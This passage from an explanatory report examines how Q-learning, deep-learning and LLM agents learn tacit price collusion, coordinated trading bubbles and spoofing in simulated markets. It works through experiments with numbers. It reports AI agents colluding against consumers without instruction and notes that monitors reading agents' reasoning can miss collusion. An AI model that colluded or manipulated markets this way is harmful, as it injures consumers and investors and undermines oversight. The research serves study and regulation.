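Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed mathematically that stable outcomes with coordinated bubbles can exist despite these obstacles. They then trained programs in simulations to see whether they would reach such outcomes. The programs could not communicate, and nobody gave them a shared plan. When feedback trading was strong, the programs converged on strategies that created bubbles, profited from the positive-feedback investors and made the market much more fragile.

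Goldstein calls basic Q-learners "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes. The programs in this study used a more sophisticated method, known as coupled Q-learning or AI planning, which has additional structure that helps them anticipate how events will develop. In principle, this deals with the problem of delayed profit, because a program that can predict the followers' purchases, and its own profit from selling to them, does not have to wait for the value of the last step to pass slowly back to the first.

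Goldstein illustrates the result with a rise in an asset's value. The price rises more than the value does, then falls back as the programs sell. In his talk slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the reversal "crash-like" and attributes it to the programs unwinding their positions together. Reactive Q-learners and traders who were not colluding behaved differently.

The programs kept to their plan with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. In a simple price-trigger strategy, traders cooperate while prices look normal and trade aggressively for a time after a price suggests someone has deviated. Goldstein says the mechanism behind the bubbles is similar but needs more to sustain it, because the behaviour is more complex.

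This is good evidence that programs can learn to amplify shocks without being told to. The designers supplied the ability to plan and the investors worth exploiting, but not the strategy. The study is weaker evidence of how likely amplification is in practice, because the result depends on strong feedback trading. Goldstein's account also gives only one price path, with no information on how large the overshoot usually was or how often it appeared. The study is still a working paper.

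Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but an algorithm responds to the same data in the same way whether its market is simulated or real. The simulated market can still differ from a real one, where positive-feedback investors who kept losing money might change their methods or run out of capital, and arbitrageurs with more money might correct the price before the bubble grew.

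Whether arbitrageurs would do so depends partly on whether they act together. The American Economic Association's conference programme *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) lists a related paper by the same three economists. In their model, bubbles can last because arbitrageurs fail to coordinate to correct wrong prices. An arbitrageur who sells an overpriced asset too early, while the others wait, can lose money.

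### A "manipulator" paid to trade

Some simulations include manipulators by design. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, published in October 2026, trains several types of trader, including one called the manipulator, on hourly cryptocurrency data. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, describes what each type is rewarded for.

All the types are rewarded for the return on their holdings after trading costs, adjusted for volatility, and penalised for holding the asset during a crash. The manipulator also receives a bonus each time it changes its position, and it gives little weight to the distant future. Aldridge describes it as a stylised stand-in for front-running, which is trading ahead of someone else's order, and wash trading, which is trading with oneself to make a market look busy.

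The bonus can make constant trading worthwhile even when prices don't change. Suppose a manipulator earns a bonus of 1 for moving all its capital into or out of the asset, and the move costs 0.2 on the same scale. If it moves half its capital every hour, it earns 0.4 an hour after costs, whatever happens to the price.

This agent's rapid trading is therefore not evidence that profit-seeking programs discover manipulation. The agent also could not have learned the trades in the earlier examples that begin with a short sale, because the rules do not allow short selling. The reward formula has no term for how the agent's own orders affect the price.

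Aldridge's own paper examines what happens when the traders' orders do move prices. It uses a mathematical model of an automated market maker, a formula common in cryptocurrency markets that sets the price according to how much of each asset is in a pool. One group of traders, the herd, always buys after the price rises and sells after it falls. The profit-seeking traders can join the herd's trade, bet against it or stay out, and they get no bonus for any of these choices.

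As in the $100 example, the impact of a trader's own orders cancels out over a round trip, so only trading ahead of the herd earns money. The average profit from joining the herd's trade is

profit per trade = price move caused by the herd × chance that the price keeps going in the same direction − fee

Betting against the herd loses money on average and is always worse than staying out. Joining the herd becomes more profitable as more traders join, because their orders make the price more likely to keep moving in the same direction.

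Suppose the herd moves the price by 0.5%, while news moves it randomly with a standard deviation of 1%. In Aldridge's model, the price then keeps its direction 69% of the time, and a single trader who joins the herd earns about 0.35% before fees. If enough traders join to move the price by another 1% when they enter, the price keeps its direction 76% of the time and each earns about 0.38%. A fee of 0.36% would therefore make joining unprofitable for a single trader but still profitable for each member of the larger group. Under a broad class of learning rules, either all of these traders end up participating or none do, depending on where the market starts.

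When the herd's push is as large as the standard deviation of the news, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average. With equally strong trading in the opposite direction, they last 1.2 periods, although volatility is the same in both cases. If all the profit-seekers join the herd, they make its runs even longer.

Market makers can offset this pressure by trading against the herd. But the model predicts that they will all leave at once when the capital following the herd crosses a threshold, and return only after that capital has fallen well below the threshold. Traders who learn to follow the herd could therefore remove liquidity as well as add to the selling.

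In this model, traders seeking only profit amplify price moves, but they choose from three strategies that Aldridge gave them rather than inventing their own. The result comes from a mathematical proof rather than from training programs. It partly supports Hall's concern about Flo. Flo would join a fall that others had started, but the model does not show it learning to start one.

### What LLM agents do

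An LLM agent may learn how to manipulate markets from its training text, which probably includes accounts of spoofing, short squeezes and market crashes, and explanations of who profited. If the agent pushes a price to trigger stop-loss orders, a researcher can't easily tell whether it learned the strategy from that text or from the market.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) put LLM agents in a simulated stock market with a working order book and instructed some to act as value investors, some to follow price trends, and others to act as market makers. The agents stuck to their assigned strategies, and the market showed several features of real ones, including bubbles and slow reactions to information.

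Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could lead many agents to act alike and so affect market stability, which is the passive amplification described earlier. An agent told to follow trends will also feed a bubble simply by doing so. Neither case shows an agent discovering that it can profit by making a price move worse.

In later simulations, too, prompts that strengthen or weaken particular habits of reasoning can make a bubble considerably larger or smaller. Firms can therefore use prompts to make their agents safer, but a seemingly harmless change to a prompt could also make a market less stable.

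LLM agents can behave differently from reinforcement learners such as Q-learners. In a simulated mutual fund where investors decide whether to withdraw their money, Q-learners coordinate well but withdraw too much when there is a risk of default, which makes the fund more fragile. LLM investors understand the structure of the problem better but differ in what they expect others to do, so their behaviour is harder to predict. A regulator could not assume that a safety test on one kind of system applied to the other.

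### Discovered or built in

| Study | What the traders were rewarded for or told to do | Where the harmful behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Trading gains in a model that includes spoofing | The researchers built it in |
| Mizuta | Profit | The program discovered it |
| Byrd | Profit | The program discovered spoofing |
| Dou | Profit, with an added ability to plan | The programs discovered coordinated bubbles |
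| *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* | Returns, plus a bonus for changing position | The reward paid for rapid trading |
| Aldridge | Profit from one of three permitted strategies | The traders selected a strategy from the list |
| Lopez-Lira | Instructions to follow an assigned trading style | Bubbles arose among agents following their instructions |

The evidence that programs can learn to amplify shocks is much weaker than the evidence that they can learn to collude. Goldstein and his co-authors found collusion with a fairly basic form of Q-learning, but they found coordinated bubbles only after giving the programs the ability to plan and placing them in a market with strong feedback trading. The spoofing studies show that a program can learn to manipulate a market by itself, but they don't show that it can learn to make an existing shock worse.

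These studies also omit the case that most resembles a real crisis, a market like Brunnermeier and Pedersen's, where a large fund has to sell everything and its rivals can profit by selling first. An experiment could train a program in such a market and vary how often forced sales happen, to test whether the program can learn to sell first from as few severe crises as a real market has.

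## How do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Research on colluding trading programs grew out of an experiment with programs that set prices for ordinary products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made pairs of Q-learning programs compete as sellers. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price and to retaliate when a rival undercut them.

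### Two Q-learners set prices

In the experiment, two firms each sell their own version of a product. Suppose it costs £1 to make and there are 1,000 potential customers. In every round both firms set their prices at the same time. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers prefer the dearer version and some buy neither. A firm's sales are

sales = 1,000 × A ÷ (A + B + 1)

where A is e^(4 × (2 − own price)), B is the same expression with the rival's price, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. At the Nash level, both firms charge about £1.47 and earn £223 a round. At the cartel level, they charge about £1.92 and earn £337.

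Each program chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the cartel price. It has no information about the customers, and its only input for each choice is the two prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations with 15 actions in each, so the program has 3,375 values to estimate.

The programs begin by choosing prices at random and explore less as training continues. Calvano and colleagues treated training as finished when neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and measured the results with a profit index:

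profit index = (profit − Nash profit) ÷ (cartel profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the cartel level. If both firms charge £1.78, for example, each earns £323 and the index is 100 ÷ 114, or 0.88. Across all the settings, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether profits fell when retaliation was impossible or unlikely to deter price cuts. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, earned only slightly more than the Nash profit. Retaliation also does little to deter programs that give little weight to future profits. When the discount factor was 0.35, the index fell from about 0.85 to 0.16, and the gaps between the 15 allowed prices could explain most of what remained.

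### What happens after a price cut

After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it follow its learned policy again. The table shows an example in which both programs had settled on £1.78. The rival's response in round 2 comes from the experiment. The size of the cut and the even price rises from round 3 are illustrative, and the profits are calculated from the sales formula.

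| Round | Price of the program that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cut | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.78 | £1.78 | £323 | £323 |
| 1 (forced cut) | £1.60 | £1.78 | £355 | £225 |
| 2 | about £1.54 | about £1.54 | £250 | £250 |
| 3 | £1.60 | £1.60 | £272 | £272 |
| 4 | £1.66 | £1.66 | £292 | £292 |
| 5 | £1.72 | £1.72 | £310 | £310 |
| 6 | £1.78 | £1.78 | £323 | £323 |

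The cut earns an extra £32 in round 1 but loses £168 over the next four rounds. In the experiment, prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and a price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. On average, a program that cut its price reduced its own discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

A program that remembers only one round can still carry out a punishment that lasts several, because each pair of prices leads to the next. After prices of £1.60 and £1.78, its policy sets a price of £1.54. After two prices of £1.54, it sets £1.60, and so on back up to £1.78. The program that first cut its price follows a similar path. It lowers its price again in round 2, even though its rival's last price was still high, so its policy already reflects the coming retaliation.

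After a very small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. The extra drop makes sense as punishment, because programs that were only returning to their usual prices would have started raising them immediately.

The programs never learned the permanent punishment used by the two traders in the earlier example. During training, each program sometimes tried a low price at random, and a permanent punishment would soon have trapped both in a price war. Policies that returned to high prices after a punishment could survive these random price cuts.

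### More firms, less information and other changes

Calvano and colleagues changed one condition at a time to see whether the high prices would last.

| Condition | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
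| One firm enters and leaves the market at random | Below 0.60 |

Random entry weakened the collusion itself the most. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. With three firms, punishments were generally longer and harsher than with two, and more exploration raised the index to about 0.75.

In all these tests, the programs saw every rival's last price, which traders can seldom do. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a 2021 follow-up by Calvano and his co-authors in which the programs could not observe one another perfectly. Given enough time to learn, the programs still kept prices high, using punishments that faded over several rounds.

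Timo Klein studied Q-learners that take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two rounds and responds only to its rival's current price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Klein also found collusion, in a market with a simpler, straight-line demand formula. But Calvano and colleagues warn that holding a price fixed may itself make coordination easier, and real software can change prices very quickly.

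### Deep reinforcement learning

A larger doubt is whether the result depends on Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* says there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the program's estimates for similar prices. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary Q-learning with three deep methods in three kinds of market. Ordinary Q-learning led to the most collusion, which they define by prices rather than by retaliation.

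The deep learners often settled nearer to the Nash level, but this depended on the market. With demand like that in the original experiment, they sometimes competed and sometimes colluded. When each firm could produce only a limited amount, they always colluded. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps using that policy's own results, was the least prone to collusion. Deng and colleagues think this is because PPO keeps exploring as it learns.

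Other researchers have also found high prices with deep learning. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), programs trained with PPO and with a deep version of Q-learning charged above the competitive price without being instructed to. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), sellers had limited stock and a fixed time to sell it. After a rival deviated, the deep learners lowered their prices, then gradually raised them back towards collusive levels. Switching to deep learning therefore does not reliably prevent high prices, although the choice of method can make them less likely.

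### Would learning take too long?

The 850,000 rounds of training would take 97 years if firms changed their prices once an hour, and eight years if they changed them every five minutes. The firms would lose money on random prices for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise above the level random pricing would produce long before training ended, so some collusion might appear early. They added that millions of interactions can occur within days or hours in financial markets, and that a firm could train its program offline in a simulation, where a whole training session takes seconds of computer time.

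Offline training is only a partial answer because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues split up trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with, the average index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then rose quickly, and the new pairs finished learning in less than a tenth of the original time, though with somewhat lower profits. A firm could do most of the slow training in a simulator, but its program would still have to learn to coordinate with its actual rivals' programs.

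More efficient algorithms could shorten the process further. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that in a study by Hettich, deep Q-learners reached high prices faster than the original programs, though they earned slightly less. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) analyses a more advanced class of algorithms that, in some runs, learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learners. It also explains why long random exploration wastes time. A rival that sets prices at random does not punish price cuts, so the best response to it cannot be a collusive policy. A program can only learn that high prices are profitable once its rival starts responding to its prices.

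### LLM agents need no training

LLM agents don't need the slow training. Fish and colleagues had them play the same pricing game for only 300 rounds, in a study first released in January 2024 and last updated in August 2026. The researchers first tested five models on a simpler task with no competitor. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price, so they used it in the main experiment.

In each round, the agent received its production cost, a maximum price and up to 100 rounds of market history. The history showed both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. The agent could also write down plans and insights for its next turn, because it had no other memory between rounds. Fish and colleagues did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was a computer program.

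The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other allowed risky experiments and stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each set, both led to prices above the Nash level. The profit-focused instructions produced higher prices, sometimes above the cartel level, and joint profits close to the maximum. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was about 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55.

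When Fish and colleagues asked, agents with either set of instructions always answered that lower prices sell more. The wording therefore seems to have changed the agents' priorities without giving them new information. A firm could accidentally raise its prices above the competitive level by including a harmless-looking sentence in its agent's instructions.

But a firm doesn't necessarily gain from the instructions that produce the highest prices. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing agents different sets of instructions, both charged above the Nash price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. If firms choose their instructions by comparing profits, some may move towards more competitive ones.

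Telling agents to value early profits more than later ones should weaken collusion, but it barely changed average prices. The agents also mentioned price wars more often than they did with the original version of the same instructions. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, may have drawn the agents' attention to it.

They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the profit-focused instructions. Its average price was 1.79 and its profits were about halfway between the Nash and cartel levels, so high prices were not limited to the earlier model.

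### Do LLM agents retaliate?

Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the agents' notes and prices. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these plans affect prices, the researchers reset past runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount.

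Fish and colleagues also found that an agent tended to charge less after its competitor had charged less. With the profit-focused instructions, when the competitor's price was 10p lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 1p lower. The link was even weaker with the other instructions. The researchers interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment.

This evidence shows that concern about price wars can raise prices, but it is weak evidence that the algorithms punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a firm that isn't trying to punish a competitor also lowers its price after the competitor does, because a lower price is now more profitable. In this game, such a firm would match between 29% and 44% of a cut. The link that Fish and colleagues found is much smaller, although the two methods are not directly comparable.

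Tran and Yu therefore tested the forced price cut on LLM agents. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. Both versions used the same random settings, so that differences would come mainly from the cut. Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, as the original experiment would suggest. Only one of the nine LLM pricing agents that worked from instructions alone punished the other agent's price cut.

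That one was GPT-5.2, run with the instructions and set-up of Fish and colleagues. On average it matched a 10% price cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Whether high prices without punishment should count as collusion is a separate dispute.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small language model with reinforcement learning, and its habits depended on its opponent in training.

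| Opponent in training | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To add a fixed amount to its costs, which gave prices near the Nash level |
| A program that copied its last price | To keep prices near the cartel level, without ever punishing a cut |
| A program that kept undercutting it | To match its opponent's price cuts |

When each model then played against a copy of itself, the second and third kinds could earn the same cartel-like profits. Only the third kind could punish a deviation, and it did so in four of nine training runs. Self-play was the least likely of the three methods to produce high prices.

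### Reading what the agents write

Most LLM agents write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so a supervisor might hope to catch collusion by reading it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with nine models in the same game, comparing what each agent wrote about its pricing with statistical patterns in the prices it set.

With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a profit index of 0.98, GPT-5 had 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.37. With three firms, all three models still earned more than the Nash profit, but their indices fell by about half or more. Most of the smaller open models charged so little that they earned less than the Nash profit, which looks more like poor judgement than healthy competition.

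Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, openly wrote that it intended to cooperate, and its prices matched that intention. It was less accurate in describing which factors drove its prices. GPT-5 described those factors most accurately and still charged above the competitive price. Lee and Park found no significant link between how accurately a model described its pricing and how much it colluded. A monitor that looks only for dishonest or inaccurate reasoning could therefore miss collusion that an agent describes truthfully.

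Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough and that supervisors also need to check prices. A person looking for plans to cooperate could have caught Sonnet 4.5 by reading its reasoning. But the same search would have missed Mistral 7B, a small open model that earned slightly more than the Nash profit, because none of the open models wrote anything cooperative.

### Mixed rivals and open agreements

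Collusion between LLM agents can also break down. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion takes longer to appear and becomes less robust as the number of agents rises from two to five. When LLM agents faced Q-learners, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. The LLM agents tried to establish cooperation through pricing patterns, but the Q-learners did not respond to them. Experiments that pair identical agents may therefore exaggerate the risk in markets where firms use different kinds of program.

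Communication may make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues let their agents influence each other only through prices, but they cite a 2026 experiment by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which LLM agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. The experiment was based on a business simulation called Vending-Bench. Such agreements are closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion. Asking a model beforehand whether it would collude may not predict its behavior. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no and described price-fixing as illegal and unethical.

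## How can trading algorithms collude without communicating?

Trading algorithms can collude without communicating by using the market price to detect and punish aggressive trading. They can also collude by accident, if they all wrongly learn that aggressive trading is unprofitable. Dou and colleagues, whose study Hall cited to support his 2024 thought experiment, found both kinds of collusion in simulations.

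The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained could observe exactly what each rival had charged. A trading program usually observes only the market price, which also reflects noise traders' orders, so it cannot reliably detect when to retaliate against a rival.

The study is still a working paper. In *Research*, Dou lists the July 2025 version as current, and the American Economic Review has asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper.

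### The Kyle market

The study builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In this model only informed traders know what an asset is really worth. Let v be the difference between the true value and what everyone else expects, so v is £12 when a share that seems to be worth £100 is really worth £112. Each informed trader places an order x in proportion to v:

x = β × v

The Greek letter β (beta) measures how aggressively the trader uses the information. Noise traders place a combined order u at the same time, which is random and averages zero. The market maker sees only the total of all the orders and sets the price from it:

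price = λ × (all informed orders + u)

This price, like v, is the difference from the expected value of £100. An informed trader's profit is (v − price) × x.

A single informed trader who buys x shares expects to move the price by λx and to earn (v − λx) × x. That profit is largest when x is v/(2λ), which moves the price halfway to the true value. Buying more would lower the total profit because the trader would earn less on every share.

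With two informed traders, the first expects to earn (v − λx₁ − λx₂) × x₁. For any given order by the second trader, the first does best by choosing

x₁ = (v − λx₂) ÷ (2λ)

At the Nash level, both traders follow this rule, so each orders v/(3λ). A cartel would place the same total order as a single trader would and split it evenly, so each would order v/(4λ). If one trader keeps to the cartel order, the rule implies that the other profits most by deviating to 3v/(8λ).

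| Outcome | Each trader's order | Price | Each trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash level | v/(3λ) | 2v/3 | v²/(9λ) |
| Cartel level | v/(4λ) | v/2 | v²/(8λ) |
| One trader deviates | 3v/(8λ) against v/(4λ) | 5v/8 | 9v²/(64λ) against 6v²/(64λ) |

The earlier example of traders buying 4,000 or 3,000 shares matches this table when v is £12 and λ is £1 per 1,000 shares. In every such market, two traders in a cartel each earn 9/8 of their Nash profit, and a trader who deviates earns a further 12.5% for one round.

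Suppose for now that the traders can see each other's orders and return to the Nash level for good after any deviation. In units of v²/λ, deviating gains 1/64 now and loses 1/72 in every later round. The loss is at least as large as the gain when

γ ÷ (1 − γ) × 1/72 ≥ 1/64

which means that the discount factor γ must be at least 9/17, as in the earlier example.

That calculation assumes that v is the same size in every round, but in the model it changes. A trader with unusually valuable information gains more by deviating today, while the later losses depend on v's typical size. If today's v is twice its typical size, the gain is four times as large, and γ must be at least 0.82 for the threat to work. When γ is 0.95, as in the main experiments, the threat works until v is about four times its typical size.

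Adding traders makes a cartel more profitable relative to competition but harder to sustain. With n traders, cartel profit is (n + 1)² ÷ (4n) times Nash profit. A trader that deviates from the cartel multiplies its own profit by the same factor, so the incentive to deviate also rises with n.

| Number of traders | Cartel profit ÷ Nash profit | Lowest γ at which the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
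| 3 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 2.78 | 0.74 |

### Why noise weakens the threat

Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how rivals who cannot see one another's actions might collude through a price-trigger strategy, in which they compete for a time whenever the market price crosses a trigger. The strategy sometimes punishes traders when nobody has deviated from the collusion, because a trigger that chance price moves never set off would also miss almost all real deviations.

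Suppose the two traders with the £112 share are each buying 3,000 shares, the cartel level. If one of them bought 4,500 instead, it would earn an extra £2,250 and raise the average price from £106 to £107.50. Both traders have a γ of 0.95, and both will return to 4,000 shares for good if the price rises above the trigger. The last column of the table shows the extra future loss a trader should expect from deviating.

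| Standard deviation of noise orders | Trigger price | Chance of punishment if nobody deviates | Chance of punishment after a deviation | Expected cost of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 shares | £106.75 | 7% | 93% | £14,500 |
| 3,000 shares | £110.50 | 7% | 16% | £1,540 |
| 3,000 shares | £103.00 | 84% | 93% | £210 |

Deviating costs a trader far more than it earns in the quiet market, but not in the noisy one. There, a high trigger misses most deviations, while a low trigger catches them but would end the cartel almost immediately even if nobody deviated, so the traders have little to lose. No trigger in the noisy market raises the expected cost of deviating above about £1,550, which is less than the £2,250 gain.

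### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues added a third group, which they call information-insensitive investors, to Kyle's informed traders and noise traders. These investors ignore news about the asset's true value. They sell when the price rises above its long-run average and buy when it falls below. The group could include individuals who trade on price charts, or pension funds that buy more insurance against losses when it is cheap. The parameter ξ (xi) measures how strongly they respond to the price. When ξ is 500, they sell 500 units for every one-unit rise.

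The market maker tries to avoid holding a large position and to keep the price close to the true value. Each round uses a new asset that expires when the round ends, such as an option on its last day, so everyone soon learns what it was worth. The informed traders know this value in advance. In a real firm, a research team would forecast the value and the program would only decide how much to trade.

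If ξ is large, the market maker mostly sets the price at which the information-insensitive investors will take the other side of the orders. Price impact λ is then about 1/ξ, or 0.002 when ξ is 500, and barely depends on what the informed traders do. The fixed λ in the calculations above therefore describes this market well.

If ξ is small, the market is close to Kyle's original one, in which the market maker sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value. λ, the amount each order moves the price, then depends on how the informed traders usually trade. When there is less noise, the market maker learns more from each order and moves the price further, so the informed traders trade less. In Kyle's model, halving the noise leads them to halve their orders.

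This makes deviations hard to detect even in a quiet market. When v has its typical size, the best deviation by one member of a two-trader cartel adds only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation to the total order. In the noisy example above, the deviation added half a standard deviation, which was already too little for any trigger to work. Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger collusion is impossible if ξ is small relative to the weight the market maker puts on accurate prices, or if there is too much noise.

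### The programs and their training

The main experiments replace the informed traders with two Q-learning programs. Before each order, a program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. With ten possible values and 31 possible prices, there are 3,100 situations (10 × 10 × 31). The program chooses among 15 orders in each, so it must learn 46,500 estimates. It has no information about how many rivals it has or how the market maker sets the price.

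The 15 orders range from slightly below the cartel level to slightly above the Nash level, so the programs choose only how aggressively to use their information. They cannot learn to amplify shocks, for example, because they cannot sell an asset when their information indicates that it is underpriced.

The programs explore less over time, as in the pricing experiment, but each still tries every order at random more than a million times. The learning rate α is 0.01. The market maker also learns, by fitting straight lines to the last 10,000 rounds. Replacing the market maker with another Q-learner did not change the results.

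Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no program's policy had changed for a million rounds. Depending on the market, this took from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, compared with 850,000 in the pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Programs that traded once every millisecond, day and night, would need between six hours and 19 months to complete that many rounds.

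Dou and colleagues acknowledge that learning in a live market would be too slow and expensive, but say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. However, the programs in their study learned together, and firms would probably train theirs separately. When Calvano and colleagues matched pricing programs that had not trained together, most of the extra profit disappeared at first.

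Dou and colleagues measured collusion with the same profit index as the pricing study. The index is 0 when profits are at the Nash level and 1 when they are at the cartel level.

### Collusion that watches the price

With ξ at 500 and very little noise, the average index was about 0.75. The programs' profits were about 10% above the Nash level, close to the maximum of 12.5% above it that a full cartel of two would earn.

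To find out what kept the programs from competing, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to the market after training the programs, then watched the next few rounds. An order worth 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off a burst of aggressive trading of about the same size. This pattern is consistent with a trigger that responds similarly to any order above a certain size. A program that was adjusting to the price would have reacted more to the larger orders.

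The burst was much weaker by the second round, and trading then returned to normal. The programs' response to the 2.5% order moved the price more than the order itself had, so the price was further from normal in the next round than when the order arrived.

The researchers then forced one program to trade too aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round at its rival's expense. In the next round, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual, as in the pricing experiment.

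Dou and colleagues trained programs that could not see the previous price, and the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs kept their profits high by responding to the previous price. Programs that had more information about past rounds colluded more.

The noise in this market was extremely low, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, while the formula for the cartel level gives a typical order of more than 100 units for each program. This remained the main form of collusion until the standard deviation reached about 2.7 units, which is still only around 2% of a program's order. Real markets may seldom have so little noise.

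### How the programs learn to punish

A Q-learner has to learn a price-trigger strategy from its rewards alone. The example of the £112 share shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose each program can buy either 3,000 or 4,000 shares.

At first, each program's rival chooses at random and buys 3,500 shares on average. Buying 4,000 shares earns £18,000 and buying 3,000 earns £16,500, so both programs learn to favour the aggressive order. When they begin to rely on what they have learned, both buy 4,000 shares. Each then earns £16,000, and their estimates for the aggressive order fall.

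Holding back alone would be worse, since it earns only £15,000 against an aggressive rival. But if both programs happen to hold back, each earns £18,000 and the next round starts from a moderate price. After a moderate price, the estimate for aggressive trading eventually drops below the estimate for holding back. Both programs then hold back, which produces another moderate price, and the cycle repeats, making holding back more profitable each time.

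After the price has moved strongly with the asset's value, the rival is still likely to trade aggressively, so an aggressive order remains the best response. This leftover habit of trading aggressively acts as the punishment. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs recognise a pattern in past prices without understanding that one of them is deterring the other.

Dou and colleagues worked out this explanation in a simplified version of the market. They have no general proof that the programs must end up colluding, because the programs and the market maker all keep adapting to one another. The evidence that the programs do collude comes from the simulations.

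### Collusion by mistake

When noise traders placed much larger orders, with a standard deviation of 100 units, the programs stopped responding to the price. An unexpected noise order no longer set off any aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, it again earned more at its rival's expense. The rival did not punish it and kept trading as before, but the program still went straight back to its usual order.

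The programs still earned well above the Nash profit. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning bias, a learner's tendency to permanently abandon aggressive actions after a few unlucky results.

A program can make this mistake with the £112 share. Suppose its rival buys 3,000 shares, and noise traders push the price either up or down by £6 with equal probability. Buying 4,000 shares then either earns the program £44,000 or loses it £4,000, an average profit of £20,000. Buying 3,000 earns £18,000 on average. The program starts with correct estimates of both averages, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores future rounds. To keep the example simple, its estimate for buying 3,000 stays at £18,000.

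| What happens after the program buys 4,000 | Profit | New estimate for buying 4,000 | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck the first time | −£4,000 | £17,600 | 3,000 |
| Good luck the first time | £44,000 | £22,400 | 4,000 |
| Good luck, then bad luck | −£4,000 | £19,760 | 4,000 |
| Good luck, then bad luck twice | −£4,000 | £17,384 | 3,000 |

When good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps buying 4,000 shares, so later results correct the error. But the program stops buying 4,000 if bad luck makes the estimate too low, and it then gets no new results to correct the error unless it happens to try the order again at random. Good luck at the start therefore only delays the program's move away from buying 4,000 shares.

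In a full simulation, bad luck would also lower the estimate for the smaller order and could make the program switch back to the larger one. But a £6 price rise costs £24,000 on 4,000 shares and only £18,000 on 3,000 shares. Because noise affects the larger order more, the program is more likely to underestimate it and stop placing it. Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion, because the program tends to avoid the order with more variable profits, although its reward contains no penalty for risk.

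One program that made this mistake alone would lose money. If both make it, each buys 3,000 shares and earns £18,000 instead of the £16,000 it would earn at the Nash level. Neither tries the larger order often enough to learn that it could earn more by deviating.

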